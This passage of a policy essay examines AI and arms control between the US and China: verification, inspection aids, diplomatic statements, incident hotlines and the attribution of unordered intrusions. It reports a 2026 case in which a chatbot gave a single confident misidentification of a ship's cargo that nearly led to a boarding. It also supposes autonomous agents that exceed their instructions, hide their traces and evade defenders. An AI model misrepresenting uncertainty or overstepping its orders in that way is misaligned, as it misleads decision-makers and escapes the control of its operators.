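A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons leaves the least evidence for outsiders to observe. For example, two command posts might each have a computer that combines satellite and radar data and recommends a launch, which an officer must approve. A camera would record much the same scene in both, even if one officer can consult other sources and has rejected recommendations during exercises, while the other has no other information and approves whatever appears on the screen. Lin points out that a fully automated chain ending in a recommendation to a national leader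 would technically keep a human "in the loop", and that automation bias would weaken even this check. Governments' pledges also leave unclear whether humans must be involved in assessing early warnings.

Lin's conclusion is right about most military software, but not about every military use of AI. A limit on very large training runs would apply to military and civilian models alike, and inspectors could use the same methods for both if they could enter the military site. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military bases because doing so would make inspectors' access harder.

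A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may also need less verification than other promises. A government that lets a machine start a nuclear war endangers itself, so most governments have a reason to keep humans in charge whatever their rivals do. Lin therefore puts more hope in each state's restraint over its own systems than in agreements. But the states Horowitz worried about, which doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike, are tempted to automate, and a rival would be unlikely to notice if they did.

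### AI as an aid to inspectors

AI may be more useful for checking ordinary arms treaties, where the objects are physical and the main difficulty is the amount of material to examine. Clymer's classifier is a simple example of software that searches satellite pictures for one kind of building. Suppose a similar system searched 100,000 industrial buildings for ten secret missile factories, detected 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine factories and about 1,000 other buildings. That would not be enough evidence to accuse a country, but it would reduce the number of buildings analysts had to study from 100,000 to about 1,000. Adding shipping records, electricity use or readings from other sensors could shorten the list further.

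AI agents might also carry out inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agent could examine secret files, design new tests as it went along and report only its verdict. Its operators could then erase its memory, which is impossible with a human inspector. Both countries would first have to trust that the agent was competent and that the other side hadn't tampered with it, which would raise many of the same problems as inspecting AI.

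The same technology makes evidence easier to fake. A government could generate invoices, maintenance logs and photographs that agreed with each other, and a system that looks for inconsistencies would find none. Consistent data can be convincing even when it is misleading, as in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real attack. Someone had to use information from outside the sensors to recognise the mistake.

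Inspectors can protect themselves against forged documents by relying more on measurements they make with their own instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz add that no comparable measurement yet shows whether an AI system will cause harm.

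As forgery improves, records supplied by the inspected country will become weaker evidence, and physical access to the objects being inspected will matter more. That access can also protect a country that has kept its word. If a rival publishes fake pictures of a secret missile factory, the accused government can invite inspectors to take their own measurements at the site.

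## US and Chinese conduct since 2024

False evidence about a rival can also arise by accident. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, but officials then investigated the report's source and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

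Their account relies on unnamed sources, four of them according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot confirm that the intelligence report was false. Four people describing the same preparations is fairly good evidence that something like this happened, but the details could still change.

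### How the doubt disappeared

According to Ynetnews's retelling of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly identified the goods. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a report in the standard format, and circulated it. By the time officials examined the source, armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air.

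A cargo list rarely shows what goods are for. A vacuum pump can serve a uranium plant or a food factory, so a careful analyst would usually offer more than one explanation. According to CNN, the chatbot gave only one. It had also mixed public and secret material, so a reader could not easily tell which part of the conclusion came from an intercept and which from the internet. Commanders trust reports in the standard format because the people who write them have normally weighed the sources. The software used that format without weighing the sources, which hid more of the uncertainty. As the report spread, each new reader also had more reason to suppose that an earlier one had checked it. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

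Losing this doubt can change a decision. Suppose the United States gains 10 points by stopping a real shipment of nuclear parts and loses 40 points by boarding an innocent Chinese ship. If p is the probability that the parts are aboard, boarding is worthwhile only when 10p > 40(1 − p), or p > 0.8. A commander who read that the probability was 0.3 would keep watching the ship or ask Beijing about it, but he would board if the same evidence were presented to him as fact.

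An earlier seizure also made the claim easy to believe. In April, American forces seized the *Touska*, an Iranian container ship that Iran's military said had been travelling from China. Cash and Blanchard report in *Trump suggests seized Iranian ship was a "gift from China"* that maritime security sources thought it was probably carrying dual-use goods. Trump suggested that some of the cargo was a gift from China, and Beijing said it objected to accusations without a factual basis. Nothing connects the *Touska* with the ship in CNN's story, but an officer who remembered the *Touska* would have found the later case less surprising.

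People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. In the 1980s, reports collected under RYaN left out the doubts of the people who wrote them. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and in this case the chatbot made it quicker to produce a convincing document from weak evidence.

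If the Americans had boarded the ship in 2026, China would have had to judge their intentions. Assuming the report was false, Chinese officials could have confirmed that the ship carried no nuclear parts, and they would have had trouble believing that the world's best-funded intelligence services sincerely thought it did. They would probably have suspected a pretext and taken the true explanation, that an analyst had trusted a chatbot, for a poor excuse.

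Somebody did check, so one can also argue that the safeguards worked, but the check came late and the public account does not include what prompted it. One source told CNN that this was not the only such case. American officials said the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it.

Rare errors matter more as use grows. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If they entered 30 million, and one in a million led to a false report that reached a commander, there would be 30 such reports in five months. (Nobody has said whether the analyst used GenAI.mil or something else.)

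### What each side can see the other doing

American officials want faster decisions partly because they fear falling behind China. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff AI tools and to build the tools into intelligence and battlefield management. A Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to fight at a speed that would leave little time for diplomacy.

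American observers have similar evidence about China in the requests that the People's Liberation Army publishes for suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. The requests are better evidence than speeches because an army has to tell companies what it wants them to build. But they do not show whether the systems worked, and an army that feared attack would request much the same equipment as one planning to attack.

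Surveillance by companies makes governments' intentions harder to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on MizarVision, a Chinese firm that says it identified American deployments in the Middle East before the war with Iran, worked out how US carrier groups refuelled, and can follow American medium-range missiles in Asia in real time. If these claims are even partly true, American forces have become easier to watch. But the firm does not list its customers, and Washington still cannot tell whether Beijing directed the work, bought the results or simply allowed it.

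The two governments' statements are not much easier to interpret. Michael Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, notes in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (War on the Rocks) that the 2026 US National Defense Strategy disclaims any wish to dominate or humiliate China. The strategy also calls for a strong defence along the chain of islands off China's coast and a favourable balance of power in the region. A state might write both passages because it seeks only security and is worried about Taiwan, or because it wants to contain China while sounding reasonable.

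Swaine also describes a crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants that he helped to organise in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting the greater distance to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese players were alarmed, because they thought the carrier was now well placed to attack and harder to hit. A single simulation proves little, but this one shows how a gesture can fail even when the other side sees it clearly.

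### Statements on human control

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported this in almost the same words, which is unusual for them.

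The statement required neither leader to give anything up, so a government planning to automate its nuclear forces could have made it too. Outsiders can hardly check compliance, so the statement constrains a leader only to the extent that a breach would be discovered. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that the statement was an important point of agreement even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Such integration is compatible with the statement, which does not cover the warning systems that inform a decision to launch.

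The official talks then lapsed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published by Sandia National Laboratories in April 2025, noted that the new Trump administration had not said whether it would continue them. It also suggested that Vice President Vance's speech at a summit in Paris pointed away from multilateral agreements.

The REAIM summits, an international series on the responsible military use of AI, fit that reading. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed the closing document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China did not. None of these documents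 was binding, so refusing to sign gave neither country any new freedom to act. The refusals mostly show that the two governments had become less willing to accept even a small embarrassment for breaking a promise.

Unofficial contacts continued. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from the two countries since 2019, and by January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, through two American administrations (Brookings, 2025). The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they began to write a glossary. Shared definitions matter because a promise to keep "human control" means little if the two governments understand the phrase differently.

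### Two accounts of the September summit

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings.

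Before Xi came to Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other about AI incidents that affect national security. In War on the Rocks (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan quotes what each side published after the summit.

| | American account | Chinese account |
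|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November 2026 | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of superintelligence | Risks and benefits of AI, and preventing its misuse and abuse |
| Incidents | They agreed to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | No channel in the passages Lonergan quotes |
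| Principle | None in the passages she quotes | AI "must be kept under human control" |

The American account describes two new arrangements, one with a deadline, while the Chinese account describes a principle and talks that may continue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported just after the summit that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. All of this can be true, because leaders can reach an understanding without signing anything. But if Washington later used the channel in a crisis and got no answer, American officials would probably see a broken promise, and Chinese officials could reply that they had never announced one.

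If the channel covers only superintelligence, which does not yet exist, neither side would have to report an incident like the one with the Chinese ship, in which a chatbot nearly caused a confrontation at sea. The Chinese wording covers every kind of AI, but it is so general that almost no policy would plainly violate it.

China's principle goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin made a joint declaration in Shenzhen that again addressed nuclear risks. Talks on those risks could include software in early-warning systems, but they would cover autonomous weapons only if all three governments explicitly agreed. If only one government claimed that the declaration covered autonomous weapons, the other two would have made no commitment on them.

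### Talking while racing

The talks have not slowed the competition. Trump, whom Lonergan quotes as saying "whoever wins AI wins", has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had argued that the American side should discuss the pace of frontier development at the September talks. It based its case on mutual self-interest and did not ask the two governments to trust each other. The parts of the two governments' published accounts that Lonergan quotes do not mention slowing down.

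A new American rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, so it might conclude that the United States wants talks to keep China quiet while the controls work. American officials could suspect that China wants talks to get the controls lifted, since Beijing argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

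This combination of rivalry and shared interest would not have surprised Schelling and Halperin. Neither side has to give up a model, a chip or a weapon to join an incident channel, so a greedy state would be as willing to join as a security seeker. Agreeing to the channel is therefore almost no evidence of either government's long-term aims. The channel could still prevent a war, even if the two governments remain rivals.

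### The hotline and the navies

Lonergan assesses the channel as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. CNAS (2021) had already recommended that governments explore such measures for military AI, but warned that competition had changed since the Cold War, when the measures first became prominent. Two Cold War agreements offer a comparison.

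| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gave the parties | A direct link between the two capitals | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet, and yearly reviews by the two navies | A line for reporting incidents |
| Who used it | Heads of government | Captains and naval staff | Not yet clear |
| What both sides could observe | Often the same movements of forces | The other ship or aircraft | Perhaps only damage inside a computer network |

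The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that aircraft from a US carrier were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft, and the message told them the purpose of the flight. The American team in Swaine's simulation needed to send a similar message, because moving the carrier did not make the team's intentions clear.

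A message like Johnson's is easy to fake, but Moscow had at least two reasons to believe it. Soviet forces could soon check whether the aircraft did what he had said, and a government caught lying would lose the use of such messages, which it might badly need in the next crisis. Both reasons are weaker for an AI incident, because the receiving government may never learn whether an intrusion was an accident. A false message would then not damage the sender's credibility.

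In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union extended their arrangements by agreeing to open centres for reducing nuclear risks. In 2013 Washington and Moscow also gave these centres the task of communicating about cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about cyber interference in the American election. This warning is the nearest precedent for the new channel. It shows that a state can use a hotline to make an accusation about software, although the hotline could not establish who was responsible.

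The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement forbade each navy to simulate attacks on the other's ships and required signals that made manoeuvres easier to interpret. Experienced naval officers then met every year to review what had gone wrong. Because captains already had rules to follow, fewer incidents needed a call between capitals. Horowitz favours a similar agreement on AI accidents. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it could build on the talks about maritime incidents that the United States and China already hold. That would probably help more than a communication line alone, at least for drones at sea, because the US and Chinese navies already have people who do this work.

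Lonergan acknowledges weaknesses in the Cold War record. Voluntary measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Diplomats can also come to value the meetings for their own sake. But she rightly notes that when a state suddenly departs from a routine it has kept for years, the change is itself a warning. An unused channel cannot provide this warning, which is a reason to use it often for small matters.

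The record of the existing military line between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. On the American side, responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the Treasury secretary proposed the channel. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department. Both governments would have to decide which officials answer calls on the channel.

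Even if officials met by the November deadline, a first exchange could do little more than settle such questions. They are the right ones to start with, because a new hotline would add little to the one that nobody answered in 2023 unless it had a duty officer, an agreed list of incidents and a time limit for replying.

### Acts that no government ordered

The discussion so far assumes that a state's acts reflect somebody's decision. Sund studies Norra's missiles because Norra's leaders chose to buy them. An autonomous AI agent weakens this assumption because it might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by an intruder. The target country would see an attack and have perhaps minutes to decide whether a government was behind it.

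Before AI, military forces sometimes did things their leaders had not ordered. On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a navigational error, and Khrushchev did not pursue the matter. Pakistani troops at Kargil may also have acted without their prime minister's full approval.

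The U-2 looked like a lost plane. A pilot's mistake usually shows no sign of planning, which helps the other side recognise it as a mistake. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can still pursue a goal skilfully. It might search a network for weaknesses, hide its traces and adapt when defenders block it, and investigators have normally taken such behaviour as a sign of a deliberate operation. A hundred copies of the agent with the same fault may do the same thing in a hundred places, so repetition is no longer good evidence of a policy. Investigators could also question the pilot, whereas an agent's written reasons may have little to do with what caused its behaviour.

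When an AI agent attacks a network, it may not be clear who was running it. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that open models are exempt from a US government review that checks AI models for dangers such as break-ins to the networks that control nuclear weapons. Many open models come from Chinese firms, and users can customise their code. A criminal group could use one to attack an American network, and investigators who identified the model as Chinese would still not know who had used it.

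A numerical example shows how much information a state can lose. Suppose Sund thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Norra is hostile. A hostile Norra would order an intrusion into Sund's nuclear command network in one month out of five, and a peaceful Norra never would. Now suppose that Norra, whether hostile or peaceful, uses autonomous agents that have a 2 per cent chance each month of intruding without an order.

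| | Chance of an intrusion in a given month | Chance that Norra ordered it, if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous agents | 2.0% | 100% |
| Agents with a 2% monthly chance of an unordered intrusion | 4.0% | 51% |
| Agents with a 0.2% monthly chance | 2.2% | 91% |

In the second row, an intrusion that would once have proved hostility leaves a 51 per cent chance that Norra ordered it. If Norra calls to say that it was an accident, the estimate should hardly change, because a guilty government would make the same call. Evidence that is hard to fake would help. If Norra could hand over convincing records in 80 per cent of real accidents but only 10 per cent of ordered attacks, receiving them would lower the chance of an order to about 11 per cent. Norra would have to keep such records before anything went wrong, and be willing to show a rival how its agents work.

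Without such evidence, Sund would face the same choice as after a machine's mistaken shoot-down. It could accept the excuse, which would invite deliberate attacks, or reject it, which would mean retaliating for real accidents.

### Proposals from Brookings and Fudan

Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals for these cases in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) shortly before the September summit. Both are participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises each one's proposals.

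Sisson argues that only people should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and health care. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

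The third row of the table shows what might happen if a rule like Sisson's cut unordered intrusions by nine-tenths. Accidents would become much rarer, but each one would be harder to excuse, because Sund would have good reason to think that any intrusion was ordered. Even after seeing convincing records, it would put the chance of an order at about 56 per cent. The rule is still worth having. If Sund retaliates whenever it thinks an order more likely than not, it would retaliate for an accident in about 0.4 per cent of months without the rule and 0.2 per cent with it. But the rule needs to be combined with the hotline and an agreed way of handing over evidence.

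Jiang's definition would have to settle some unclear cases. A person might approve each cyberattack, approve a campaign and let an agent choose the targets, or only have the power to stop an agent that has already begun. Both governments could call all three "human control". Jiang worries that they could use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy, and a government that discovered this during a crisis would suspect deceit even though the wording had only been vague.

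His hotline is meant for accidents in which one country's defensive software responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. The first government could then report that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" may be the most useful message, because it is the only one an official could honestly send within minutes. It would also fit the Chinese system better than Freeman's account might suggest, provided that the leadership approved the wording in advance and let duty officers send it without further approval.

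Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Both are wary of anything that might slow their own technology, but most of the proposals would not. For example, keeping an AI agent out of a rival's nuclear command network unless a person orders it in would not limit research, chips or the size of a model. The burden would fall mainly on cyber commanders, who would lose some speed against a few targets, and on intelligence agencies, because an agent placed in a network to spy can look much the same as one placed there to attack. Sisson's rule covers attacks, so the two governments would still have to decide how to treat agents used for spying.
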